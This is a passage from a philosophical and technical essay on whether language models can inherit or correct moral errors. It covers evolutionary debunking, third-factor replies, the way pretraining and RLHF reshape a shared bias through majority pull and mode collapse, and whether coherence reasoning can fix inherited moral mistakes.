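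The dispute matters more if some people do have moral knowledge. If a model doesn't believe anything, as may be the case, the strict transmission view implies that nobody can gain moral knowledge just by taking its word. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio uses cases like Lackey's to argue that AI systems can give users knowledge even if the systems have no mental states. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, as a scientist might use an analogy, without assuming that they have human minds. On either approach, the practical question is whether a user has good reason to rely on the model's verdict.

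Knowledge somewhere in the training text would not guarantee that a model acquires it. Graham describes a country where an army plotting a coup threatens the reporters, and all but one agree to report that the president has been assassinated, whether or not it happens. The president is in fact assassinated, and the exception, Adler, sees it and reports it. Graham argues that a man who happens to pick up Adler's newspaper does not learn of the death, because he could so easily have picked up another paper and believed it instead. Similarly, some moral writers may have reasoned their way to the truth, but training a model to predict text does not give their sentences extra weight for being true.

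Ratings create a different problem. A model may give a true moral verdict that it would have given even if the verdict were false, because raters liked it. Lackey describes a similar case, in which a woman truthfully reports seeing an orca but would have reported one even if she hadn't seen it, to promote a whale-watching business. Graham and Bachman list this case among those in which a speaker knows something but the hearer does not come to know it from the speaker.

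### Attempts to break the chain

A model has no children to favour and no genes to pass on, which removes some sources of error. Kahane's doting mother, for example, has a motive to invent excuses for her son that a model lacks. If the only problem with human moral judgement were that people bend it to suit their own interests in each new case, a system without those interests might judge better.

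But natural selection may also have shaped the general rules that people write down. A model has no fitness interests, so it doesn't acquire the bias directly, but it can copy the bias by learning those rules. Similarly, the visitor never took the pill but got her belief from people who had. Training can also introduce pressures of its own, as the orca case suggests.

A different proposal is that a model learns what people believe about morality, not the moral beliefs themselves. Carter and Nickel report a similar idea from Sebastian Kletzl. Someone lecturing on Plato's *Parmenides* will introduce some claims with "Plato says that..." and state others plainly, but the whole lecture is about what Plato says. If we interpret a model's answer the same way, "parents owe more to their own child" is short for "people generally hold that parents owe more to their own child".

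Evolutionary debunking doesn't threaten that claim, because human writing is good, if skewed, evidence of what humans think, just as the guidebook is excellent evidence of what the villagers think. A problem arises when someone uses the answer to decide what to do. A father deciding whether to leave his money to his daughter or to a malaria charity probably already knows that most people favour their children, and he wants to know whether they are right. To infer that a belief is true because people hold it, he has to assume that people's beliefs on the subject tend to be true, which the debunker denies.

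The most promising proposal is that a model also learns many non-moral facts. Its training text includes research on how children fare in different kinds of household, which animals have the nerves needed to feel pain, and how often the offspring of close relatives fall ill. Evolution may have distorted our moral views without distorting these findings, and they can correct a moral belief that rests on a factual mistake. If someone thinks it is fine to boil lobsters alive only because he thinks they feel nothing, evidence that they feel pain removes his reason.

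But facts alone cannot settle the moral question. If the visitor learned that the French army had fled south that evening, she could infer that Napoleon had lost, because winning armies rarely flee. If a model learns that a stranger's child would gain far more from a sum of money than one's own child would, it cannot infer who should get the money without a premise about what parents owe, and it would have to take that premise from human writing too. Non-moral facts therefore help against local debunking, which leaves some moral premises undoubted. They help against global debunking only if we are entitled to start from at least one moral claim, such as that pain is bad.

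### Third-factor replies

Several moral realists defend such a starting point. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) thinks the hardest problem for realists is explaining why our moral beliefs match moral truths that do not depend on us. The match could arise because the truths cause our beliefs or because our beliefs determine what is true, but Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, points out that Enoch's kind of realist rejects both explanations. The remaining explanation is that a third factor is responsible for both the beliefs and the truths.

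Enoch proposes survival. Klenk quotes his assumption that survival or reproductive success "is at least somewhat good". The explanation then runs in three steps:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who valued whatever helped them to survive and reproduce.
2. Survival is good, so what promotes it tends to be good too.
3. Natural selection therefore pushed people towards valuing things that tend to be good, although nobody had to detect goodness for this to happen.

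Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* uses pleasure and pain instead. Natural selection made people enjoy nourishing food, their children's welfare and the respect of their group, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then these things are usually good for the people who enjoy them. On this account, evolution made certain things good by making them pleasant, and by the same mechanism it made us value them, rather than giving us a way to detect values that already existed.

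Street anticipated an argument of this kind and objected that a sensation counts as pain only if we are averse to it, so the badness of pain depends on our attitudes and does not help the realist. Skarsaune answers that realists claim only that moral truth is independent of our judgements, so it can still depend on what hurts.

Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of mental faculties, such as reason. According to *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a critical account on the theistic site Moral Apologetics, he holds that if rights exist at all, any creature with certain faculties is guaranteed to have rights. Natural selection favoured those faculties because they were useful, and they also enable creatures to believe that they have rights. So if rights exist, any creature able to believe it has rights would have them.

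Critics say all these replies beg the question, because the realist answers a challenge to our moral beliefs by assuming one of them. Klenk notes that some circularity is hard to avoid when explaining why any class of beliefs is reliable. If you tested your mathematics by working out the 42nd decimal place of pi, you would have to check the result against something else you believe about mathematics. But he thinks the moral case is worse than it looks. Andrew Moon had suggested that a belief can block a defeater if one acquired it beforehand, like Anton's belief that he was immune. But people have no moral beliefs that predate the influence of natural selection.

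Skarsaune tries to avoid the charge by not assuming that pleasure is good. He argues that if pleasure is usually good, evolution has influenced many of our values in the right direction. If pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad, then many of our moral beliefs are false, and this consequence is no objection to realism. The argument successfully defends realism against the accusation of absurdity, but it does not help someone who wants to know which of the two situations we are in. That person still has to rely on the conviction that pain is bad. Most people would rather do that than give up the conviction, and it is hard to call them unreasonable.

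If a third factor does align some human beliefs with moral truth, a faithful copy of those beliefs will be aligned too. For example, if it is good for children to eat, the sentence "it is good for children to eat" is true whoever produces it, including a language model that does not need food. Copying can preserve the information about moral truth in the original beliefs but cannot add to it.

The alignment can fail to carry over in three ways, though.

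Some of these beliefs are about the believer. On Wielenberg's account, a person who thinks "I have rights" has the faculties that make it true. A model can produce the same sentence by imitating people, whether or not it has those faculties, so producing the sentence does not guarantee that the model has rights. This problem does not arise for "Human beings have rights", because its truth does not depend on who says it.

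A copied belief can also go out of date. In Skarsaune's account, what people value follows what they enjoy. If people who once dreaded living alone came to enjoy it, they would think better of it, and it would have become better for them. A model that learned from the older writing would still describe living alone as a misfortune until someone retrained it.

Finally, third factors may not cover the judgements most likely to be distorted. Skarsaune discusses three tendencies from Street's paper that seem to have little to do with pleasure and pain: returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruism, and treating outsiders worse than insiders. He allows that evolution may have misled us in such areas, but thinks its influence there is weaker, since Christian ethics rejects the first tendency, some followers of Nietzsche reject the second, and most people he knows reject the third.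 Third factors cover only part of the belief about parents. Parents enjoy their children's welfare, which on his account makes it good for the parents, but it does not follow that they *owe* more to their own child than to a stranger's. Third-factor replies therefore work better against global debunking than against local debunking, and partiality remains open to challenge in both people and models.

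### Could the beliefs easily have been false?

Clarke-Doane judges debunking arguments by a modal test, which considers what could have happened as well as what did. On his view, learning where our beliefs came from undermines them only if it gives us reason to doubt that they would have matched the truth had it been different, or to think that we could easily have had false ones. The Humanist notes that such tests face difficulties if moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. It then makes little sense to ask what we would have believed if they had been different.

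The remaining question is whether we could easily have been wrong. That would be so if the truth could easily have been different while our belief stayed the same, or if our belief could easily have been different while the truth stayed the same. Napoleon could have won at Waterloo, but basic moral truths, if they are necessary, could not have been different, so only our beliefs could have been. A strong evolutionary explanation can then help the believer. If natural selection would have led almost any creatures like us to think that parents have special duties, we could not easily have thought otherwise. So if that belief is true, we could not easily have been wrong about it.

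Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)* questions whether evolution was so constrained, since it branched in many directions and we can easily imagine it producing creatures with our intelligence but different moral beliefs. But a path that is easy to imagine may not have been easy for evolution to take. A stronger objection, also in The Humanist, is that most moral beliefs concern changeable matters, such as how a society should share out risks, and are not necessary even if some general principles are.

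The test also seems to pass some beliefs that it should reject. Suppose a pill always makes people believe that 17 times 24 is 408. The answer is right and could not have been different, but anyone who discovered that their belief came from the pill should still do the multiplication. Clarke-Doane could reply that the person might easily have taken a different pill that gave a wrong answer. Whether the belief passes then depends on whether we describe its source as this pill or as any pill the person might have taken. The same choice arises for evolution, which we can describe as the actual history of human beings or as any history that might have produced intelligent life.

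Moral truth does not depend on who is asking, so the half of the test that concerns truth is the same for a model, but the half that concerns belief can come out very differently. A developer might have chosen other text or hired other raters, and a user might have phrased the question another way. Even with all of that fixed, a model that gives the partial answer about parents in 70 conversations out of 100 could easily have given the opposite answer in any one of them. A belief that people could hardly have avoided may therefore be one that could easily have been false in the model. Training that raised the figure to 95 would bring the model closer to passing the test if the partial answer is true, but would make the mistake harder to avoid if it is false.

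### Inheriting a verdict and inheriting a concept

Most of these arguments, including Street's, concern verdicts, but Joyce's mainly targets the concept of moral obligation. The Humanist calls Street's approach content debunking and Joyce's capacity debunking, and considers capacity debunking the more serious threat to realism. A realist who accepts that evolution distorted some verdicts can look for others that it did not distort, but every verdict about what people owe one another uses the concept of obligation, so doubt about the concept affects them all. The capacity debunker also has less to prove, because they don't need to explain why people came to favour kin or resent cheats. But capacity debunking doesn't explain particular verdicts, so a researcher who wants to know whether models have inherited a particular bias still has to study those verdicts.

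An argument can debunk a verdict without threatening the concept it uses, although debunking the concept would threaten every verdict that relies on it. After learning about the pill, the visitor no longer has good reason to believe that Napoleon lost, but she still knows what losing a battle means, and she needs that concept to find out whether he did. Similarly, someone who decides that favouring one's own child is a mistake may conclude that parents *owe* all children the same. That conclusion uses the concept of obligation as much as the original belief did.

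To learn a verdict that deserves trust, a model needs writers who tended to get the answer right, but it can learn a concept from writers who are wrong about every case. It only needs to learn which cases they apply the word to and what they infer from it. A child in a village of witch-hunters can learn what the villagers mean by "witch", although there are no witches. In the same way, a model could learn the concept of obligation whether or not anyone has obligations.

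A concept can also be poor without being empty. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, compares certain disagreements to one between two communities that take different distinctions as basic. Both communities may speak truly in their own terms and still disagree about whose distinction is more natural. If humans group together duties that a better moral theory would separate, a model that inherits their concept might use it to make true statements and still miss an important distinction between those duties.

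## Statistical models of what training does to an error most writers share

Pretraining tends to preserve an error that most writers share, while later training steps can make it more uniform, enlarge it or reverse it. Simple mathematical models leave out a great deal, but we can use them to explain these effects and to work out what should happen to a common judgement before looking at real language models.

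### Why prediction preserves a majority view

Suppose that 60 per cent of the written judgements on the subject hold that parents owe more to their own child than to a stranger's, and 40 per cent deny it. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the writer actually wrote, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The average penalty is the cross-entropy. If the model gives probability *q* to the partial answer, the cross-entropy is

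−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

The cross-entropy is lowest when 0.6/*q* = 0.4/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.6 and a cross-entropy of 0.67, using natural logarithms. A model that gave the majority answer a probability of 0.9 would score 0.98, which is worse, because it would give a probability of only 0.1 to the answer that 40 per cent of writers choose. The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct.

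Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the general version of this result, in which the model with the lowest cross-entropy reproduces the average of its writers' distributions. They also prove that such a model cannot outperform its best writer if we sample from it without adjustment.

Their idealised setting assumes that the model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern, that every writer faces the same range of questions, and that each writer is equally likely to have answered any given question. A real model has seen a limited number of discussions of parental duty and has to generalise from similar ones. The 60 per cent figure also describes the text, which may not match public opinion.

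The share depends on context too. A model trained on both sermons and philosophy exams can learn that their answers tend to differ, so the wording of a question may lead it to answer more like one kind of writer than another. Pretraining roughly preserves the balance of opinion in text that resembles the conversation so far.

### Shared error and individual error

A yes-or-no question doesn't show how far off people are. Suppose instead that they say, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly parents should favour their own child, and that the correct answer is 30. We can write each person's answer as

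judgement = truth + shared error + individual error

Shared error pushes most people's judgements the same way, while individual error varies from person to person and averages out. Suppose the shared error shifts the average answer by 10 points, to 40, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 20. One person's typical error, measured as a root mean square, is √(10² + 20²), or about 22.4 points. If we average the answers of *n* people whose individual errors are independent, the typical error becomes √(10² + 20²/*n*).

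| People averaged | Typical error, in points | Portion of the squared error that is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 20% |
| 10 | 11.8 | 71% |
| 100 | 10.2 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 99.96% |

The average judgement of 10,000 writers is more than twice as accurate as one writer's, and almost all of its remaining error is the shared distortion. Adding a billion more writers would not bring the error below 10.

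We also cannot detect the shared error by checking whether people agree, because moving everyone's answer up by 10 points leaves the differences between them unchanged. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) shows that the same problem affects language models. Six models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real survey results. Of the variance in the errors, 58 per cent was common to all six models, so averaging the models or looking for disagreement between them could not expose that part.

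Human data did help. Zerhoudi used data from seven of the countries to estimate the shared error on each question, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Corrections from unrelated questions made the estimates worse, so the improvement depended on knowing the error for that particular question. But the correct answers in this study were what people in each country think, which a survey can establish. There is no comparable set of moral questions with independently verified answers.

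A shared error can also cancel when we compare two cases. If people overrate every family duty by 10 points, they may still be right that parents owe more to a child than to a cousin. The error cancels only if it is the same size in both cases, and kin selection gives us reason to expect a larger error for closer relatives.

Forecasting offers a better test of inheritance, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of models with those human forecasters made before ChatGPT appeared, and finds a correlation of 0.87 across five categories of question. The paper presents this as evidence that models inherited human biases from their training data. The evidence is weak because there are only five categories, but the result is what we would expect from the error model.

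### When a majority is likely to be right

For a yes-or-no question, the counterpart of averaging is a majority vote. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the first theorem about majority votes to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. He assumed that voters choose between two options and that each has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as voters are added, and its reliability approaches certainty, but if the chance is below one half, more voters make the majority more likely to be wrong.

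A majority's accuracy changes abruptly as each voter's accuracy crosses one half. If 1,001 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. At 45 per cent, the majority is wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. A distortion that makes each person only slightly less reliable can therefore turn a majority that is almost always right into one that is almost always wrong, without making the vote look any less decisive.

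A majority vote can be less accurate than a single voter even when each voter is right more often than not. Suppose that voters are right 80 per cent of the time on questions about honesty but only 30 per cent of the time on questions about family. If there are equal numbers of each, a single voter is right 55 per cent of the time. The majority in a large group gets nearly every honesty question right and nearly every family question wrong, so it is right about 50 per cent of the time.

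In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the theorems' two main assumptions, competence and independence, are in fundamental tension. People often become competent by reading the same books and arguing with one another, which also gives them the same mistakes. Moral writers share these influences and an evolutionary history. In a handbook chapter of the same name, Dietrich and Spiekermann add that jury theorems assume an objectively correct option. Anyone who denies that there is a correct answer about parents can still count the votes, but cannot use Condorcet's theorem to conclude that the majority is probably right.

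### Majority pull when a model answers

Majority pull is the tendency of a training or sampling step to give the most common answer more probability than its share among people. A sampling setting called temperature can cause it without any further training. At temperature 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to its probability. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answers. With two possible answers, a temperature of 0.5 raises a probability of 60 per cent to 69 per cent, and at zero the model always gives the most likely answer.

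This can make a model better than the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on chess games between people below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their most common move tends to be sensible. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because their moves were less varied.

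Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Each of 100 simulated experts had the right answer to only 20 per cent of the questions and randomly chosen wrong answers to the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80 per cent correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to 20 per cent at temperature 1.

A right answer that only 20 per cent of experts know can win such a vote because the wrong answers are scattered among many alternatives. But on a yes-or-no question about what parents owe, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a majority vote is unreliable when they do.

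They also describe how a model can outperform its sources when people write more about the subjects they know best. Lawyers, for example, comment more often on law, so their knowledge gets extra weight in the text on legal questions. For the same to happen with morality, people would have to write most about the moral questions they judge best. But someone strongly attached to family may write a great deal about family duties whether or not that attachment improves their judgement.

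### Majority pull when ratings train a model

Training on ratings can pull a model much more strongly toward the answer most raters prefer. The developer uses raters' choices between answers to give each possible answer a score, called a reward, and trains the model to score highly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) observes that, with nothing to restrain it, the model would do best by giving the highest-scoring answer every time, even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it.

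Developers therefore penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let *π*₀(*y*) be the original probability of answer *y*, *π*(*y*) its new probability and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training aims to maximise

Σ *π*(*y*)*r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

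The first term is the average reward and the second is the penalty, whose strength is *β*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, we include a Lagrange multiplier *λ* for that constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

*r*(*y*) − *β*(log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + 1) + *λ* = 0

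and rearranging gives

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

To apply the formula, we need the rewards. Xiao and colleagues describe the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, on which the gap between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer the partial answer, matching its share of the text. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases, and the odds after training are

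1.5 × 1.5^(1/*β*)

With *β* at 1, the partial answer's share rises from 60 to 69 per cent. It reaches 77 per cent at 0.5 and 98.9 per cent at 0.1, although no writer or rater has become more partial. The share rises because the majority's preference counts twice, once in the text and once in the ratings, and a weaker penalty (a lower *β*) gives the ratings more weight. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy matches the raters' preferences when *β* is 1 and the original model gives both answers equal probability, a condition that real models seldom meet.

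Training also treats a divided population of raters and a hesitant one identically, because both can produce the same reward gap. A gap of log 1.5 could mean that 60 per cent of raters firmly believe in special duties and 40 per cent firmly reject them, or that every rater finds the question close and chooses the partial answer six times in ten.

If most raters disagree with the text, the model can end up favouring their answer. If 60 per cent of them prefer the *impartial* answer, the partial answer's share falls from 60 per cent to 50 at a *β* of 1, and to 2.5 at a *β* of 0.1. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training towards the best policy makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of exp(*r*/*β*) is higher among answers that show it than among those that don't. Because the exponential rises steeply, a few answers with very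 high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. A handful of moving defences of parental love might therefore make the partial answer more common even if raters usually preferred the impartial one.

Raters also judge whole answers, not just verdicts, so the most likely answer after training may be one that hardly anybody wrote. Suppose that 2 per cent of the text gives the answer "it depends on the family", and that raters prefer this to the partial answer by 4 to 1. At a *β* of 0.1, the formula gives the hedged answer more than 99.9 per cent of the probability.

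### Recent theory on collapse and how to prevent it

These calculations describe the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Stopping early can leave a model closer to where it started. But recent theoretical work suggests that the loss of minority answers comes largely from the objective itself, not just from imperfect training.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings tend to favour a single kind of answer, because small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability. If two answers have the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, however weak the KL penalty. Raters who considered both views about parents equally good would therefore preserve the text's 60 to 40 split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement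 Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to disagree. It proves that a positive penalty leaves some probability on every answer the original model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is sound, but that probability can be tiny. A 2026 summary of GX-Chen and colleagues' work gives 0.001 as an example of a low *β*. In our example, that would leave the minority view with a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁶, too low for anyone ever to see it.

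The proof also assumes that the model can represent the best policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers training that rewards every valid answer equally. The ideal is to keep all the valid answers in their original proportions, but if the model can't represent that mixture, a low *β* tends to push it towards a few valid answers, or just one.

The proposed remedies aim for different distributions. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety that makes the model's answers match the raters' preferences, which gives 60 per cent in our example. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but unlikely answers until all good answers are equally probable. If both views count as good, each gets 50 per cent.

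Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, propose a method that lets the developer set the proportions. It maximises the usual objective while keeping the mix of perspectives close to a chosen target. They prove that this changes how often each perspective appears but not the relative probabilities of answers within each perspective. A developer could use it to keep the partial view at 60 per cent, for example. However, none of these remedies uses evidence about which view is correct, so they protect the minority whether it is right or wrong.

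### A larger bias or a more uniform one

Amplification can make an error larger or more uniform. The two are hard to separate on a yes-or-no question. If the partial answer is wrong, a rise in its share from 60 to 98.9 per cent makes the model's answers more uniform and more often wrong, but doesn't make the view itself more extreme.

Suppose the correct answer is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the judgements in the text follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose also that the raters' preferences follow a curve of the same width and that the model is trained with a *β* of 0.1. The formula's result then depends on where the raters' curve is centred.

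| Centre of the raters' preferences | Model's average answer | Bias | Spread (standard deviation) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on ratings | 40 | 10 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 40, the same as the text | 40 | 10 | 6 | 11.7 |
| 50, more partial than the text | 49.1 | 19.1 | 6 | 20.0 |
| 30, the correct answer | 30.9 | 0.9 | 6 | 6.1 |

When raters share the writers' bias, training removes most of the variation and leaves the bias unchanged. When raters are more biased than the writers, the bias nearly doubles, but a typical answer becomes slightly more accurate because the model no longer gives very wrong answers in either direction. A test that measured only typical error would show an improvement, so researchers have to measure the average and the spread separately to find out what happened to the bias.

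Making a bias more uniform can do harm even if the bias gets no larger. When people disagree, a reader can see that the matter is in dispute and may meet someone who is right. If a model gives everyone nearly the same answer, readers lose that warning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* raises this concern about forecasting, where someone with a mistaken view might consult a model, get the same answer, and miss a chance to correct the mistake. Rewarding a model for making its judgements consistent with one another could make its answers more uniform, whatever the effect on the bias.

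### What copying cannot add

The calculation in which training almost eliminated the bias assumed raters whose preferences centred on the truth. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why the improvement had to come from somewhere like that. Consider the chain

moral truth → human belief → text → model

where each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. The mutual information between two things, written *I*, is the amount that learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other. The inequality states that

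*I*(truth; model) ≤ *I*(truth; text) ≤ *I*(truth; belief)

For example, suppose half the questions in a large set of moral questions have the answer "yes", and people are right 80 per cent of the time whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Their belief about a question then carries 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer. If writers misreport their beliefs one time in ten, the text is right 74 per cent of the time and carries 0.17 bits. If the model then miscopies the text one time in ten, it is right 69 per cent of the time and carries 0.11 bits. If the global debunker is right that human belief has no connection with moral truth, the amount of information is zero at every stage.

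The arrow from truth to belief need not mean that moral truths cause beliefs. If a third factor such as survival explains why the two match, they still share information, and the inequality applies to later steps. If moral truths are necessary, the answer to a single question may not be able to vary. Using a large set of questions avoids this difficulty because answers differ from one question to another.

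The inequality limits information but allows accuracy to improve. Someone who answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly provides as much information as someone who answers 80 per cent correctly, because we can reverse their answers. Likewise, subtracting 10 points from every judgement about parents would remove the shared error without violating the inequality. But we couldn't learn that 10 was the right number to subtract from judgements that all contain the same error.

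The inequality also does not prevent a model from outperforming every individual writer, because the limit applies to the text as a whole, which can contain far more information than any one person has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes the information that data contain from the information a particular method can extract, and more computation can increase the amount extracted. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the related criticism that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Learners with limited computing power can gain from having the same material in a more usable form. If one writer establishes that lobsters feel pain and another argues that causing needless pain is wrong, a model might draw a conclusion about cooking lobsters that neither writer drew.

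The chain breaks when the model gets information about moral truth that did not pass through human belief. In chess, game results can provide this kind of independent information, and in mathematics a proof-checking program can. More ratings would not break the chain if the raters' opinions belong to the same body of human belief, and neither would training a model on its own answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to this kind of self-training and finds that each round can only preserve or reduce the information the model already had, unless outside data or an independent check enters the process.

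In ethics, reasoning is the most plausible way for a model to avoid depending on inherited opinion. A calculator multiplies 17 by 24 without relying on what people believe, and if reasoning alone can establish some moral truths, a model might reach them in a similar way. But if every moral argument needs a moral premise, and the model takes its premises from human writing, its conclusions still depend on inherited opinion.

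## Philosophical arguments on whether consistency can correct inherited moral error

If a model could work out which of its inherited moral beliefs fit together, it might find mistakes that most writers share, even without new evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that something similar happens with factual mistakes. In *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, a 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said that one of the company's base models could add 20-digit numbers with about 99.9 per cent accuracy, although the arithmetic on the internet is less reliable. He thought this was because the rule for addition is simpler to learn than a mixture of right and wrong answers. He said the same might be true more widely, because "there's some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", and lies do not fit into it.

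A rule can reveal an error that nearly everyone makes, which averaging people's judgements cannot do. If most people forgot to carry a digit in one kind of sum, a majority vote would give the wrong answer, but someone who had learned the rule from other sums could find the mistake. A model able to correct the mistake might still repeat it, though, because pretraining rewards predicting the text, and repeating the mistake would predict it better.

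### How coherence could fill gaps and correct errors

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) reconstructs the argument behind Amodei's remark. A set of beliefs is *consistent* if it neither contains nor implies a contradiction. It is *coherent* if the beliefs also support one another, so that some can be inferred from others. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, because unrelated beliefs seldom contradict each other and people can often remove a contradiction by adding a qualification, as ancient astronomers added extra circles to the planets' orbits.

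Queloz illustrates coherence with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid of three rows and three columns contains one x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. The truths about this grid include:

- There is exactly one x.
- It is not in the top row.
- It is not in the bottom row.
- It is not in the right-hand column.
- It is not in the right-hand square of the middle row.

If we delete the statement about the right-hand column, we can recover it from the other four. From those four, we know the x is in the middle row but not in that row's right-hand square, so it can't be in the right-hand column. A model could fill a gap in its training text the same way.

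Correcting an error is harder. Suppose the text wrongly states that the x *is* in the right-hand column. This contradicts the other four statements taken together, so a careful reader can tell that something is wrong. But the reader could remove the contradiction by rejecting the true statement about the right-hand square instead of the false one. That would leave a consistent description of a grid with the x on the wrong side, which also fits Rescher's two remaining facts, that the x is not in the middle column and not on a diagonal.

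The reader needs a statement that deserves more trust than the others. Queloz compares the task to a detective's. Several witnesses may agree on a false story, but it will probably eventually contradict something the detective has established beyond doubt, and the detective can then reconsider everything those witnesses said. A developer could likewise give extra weight to authoritative sources and use them to settle conflicts elsewhere in the data. A good atlas could serve this purpose for geography, but choosing an authoritative source for ethics would mean taking a side on the questions the model is supposed to help with.

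Coherence can also spread an error. Queloz cites a principle named after the medieval philosopher Walter Burley. If *P* and *Q* are both true, then "*P* or not-*Q*" is also true. Someone who comes to believe that *P* is false, but keeps believing "*P* or not-*Q*", has to conclude that *Q* is false, whatever *Q* is. A careful reasoner who gave up *P* would also give up "*P* or not-*Q*", because *P* was the only reason to believe it. But nothing guarantees that training adjusts a model's beliefs this carefully, and a mistaken moral premise could displace correct judgements that conflict with it.

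### If moral truths do not form a system

Queloz doubts that coherence gives a model as much help in ethics as in geography, because moral truths may not form a connected system. His argument rests on value pluralism, a view that Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams defended. He takes it to involve four claims:

1. There are many distinct values, and they are not all forms of one basic value such as happiness.
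2. Some values conflict by their nature, and not only because time or money is short.
3. In many cases there is no common unit for weighing them and no general rule for deciding between them.
4. Truths about values therefore need not fit together into a consistent and coherent whole.

Pluralists think people can have good reasons for choosing one value over another, such as kindness over candour at a funeral. But those reasons depend on the situation and do not provide a formula for deciding other cases.

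Pluralists treat a conflict between values differently from a conflict between beliefs about geography. Someone who believes both that Paris is west of Prague and that it is east of Prague has made a mistake, and should be less confident of both beliefs until they find it. But if being honest means telling a friend the truth and being kind means keeping quiet, a pluralist sees no mistake. The person has to decide which value matters more this time, and the one they overrule still counts, so they may feel regret or owe the friend an apology.

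Making a model's values consistent could therefore make them less accurate. Queloz criticises one method for extracting norms from a language model because it filters out norms that conflict. He prefers systems such as Kaleido, which lists the values relevant to an act and whether each supports or opposes it. But even Kaleido can't infer missing values from those in its data, as a reader can infer missing entries in Rescher's grid. Queloz concludes that the less systematic ethics is, the more people must decide for themselves, because only the person who has to act can settle what is most important to them.

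Philosophers who think ethics is systematic can reply in several ways. On the Kantian view that Queloz describes, nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if someone cannot carry out two apparent duties together, at least one of them is not a duty. Utilitarians hold that every value matters only as a contribution to well-being, so all conflicts can be settled by comparing those contributions. Joshua Greene finds utilitarianism attractive for machines partly because it offers "a unified system for weighing values".

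Pluralists respond that systematic moral theories explain away real conflicts between values. They also question how morality could have come to form a system, given that our values are a jumble left by many different traditions. But this history explains only why our moral *beliefs* are unsystematic. If moral truth is independent of what anyone believes, as realists hold, it could be much more systematic than the traditions through which people have tried to describe it.

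A more modest reply is that consistency remains useful even if pluralism is true. An act can be both honest and unkind without contradiction. Pluralism mainly threatens coherence, the hope of inferring one moral truth from another. A pluralist can still accept that two cases alike in every relevant respect must receive the same verdict, and that principle is enough to generate one of the best-known arguments in ethics.

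### The drowning child

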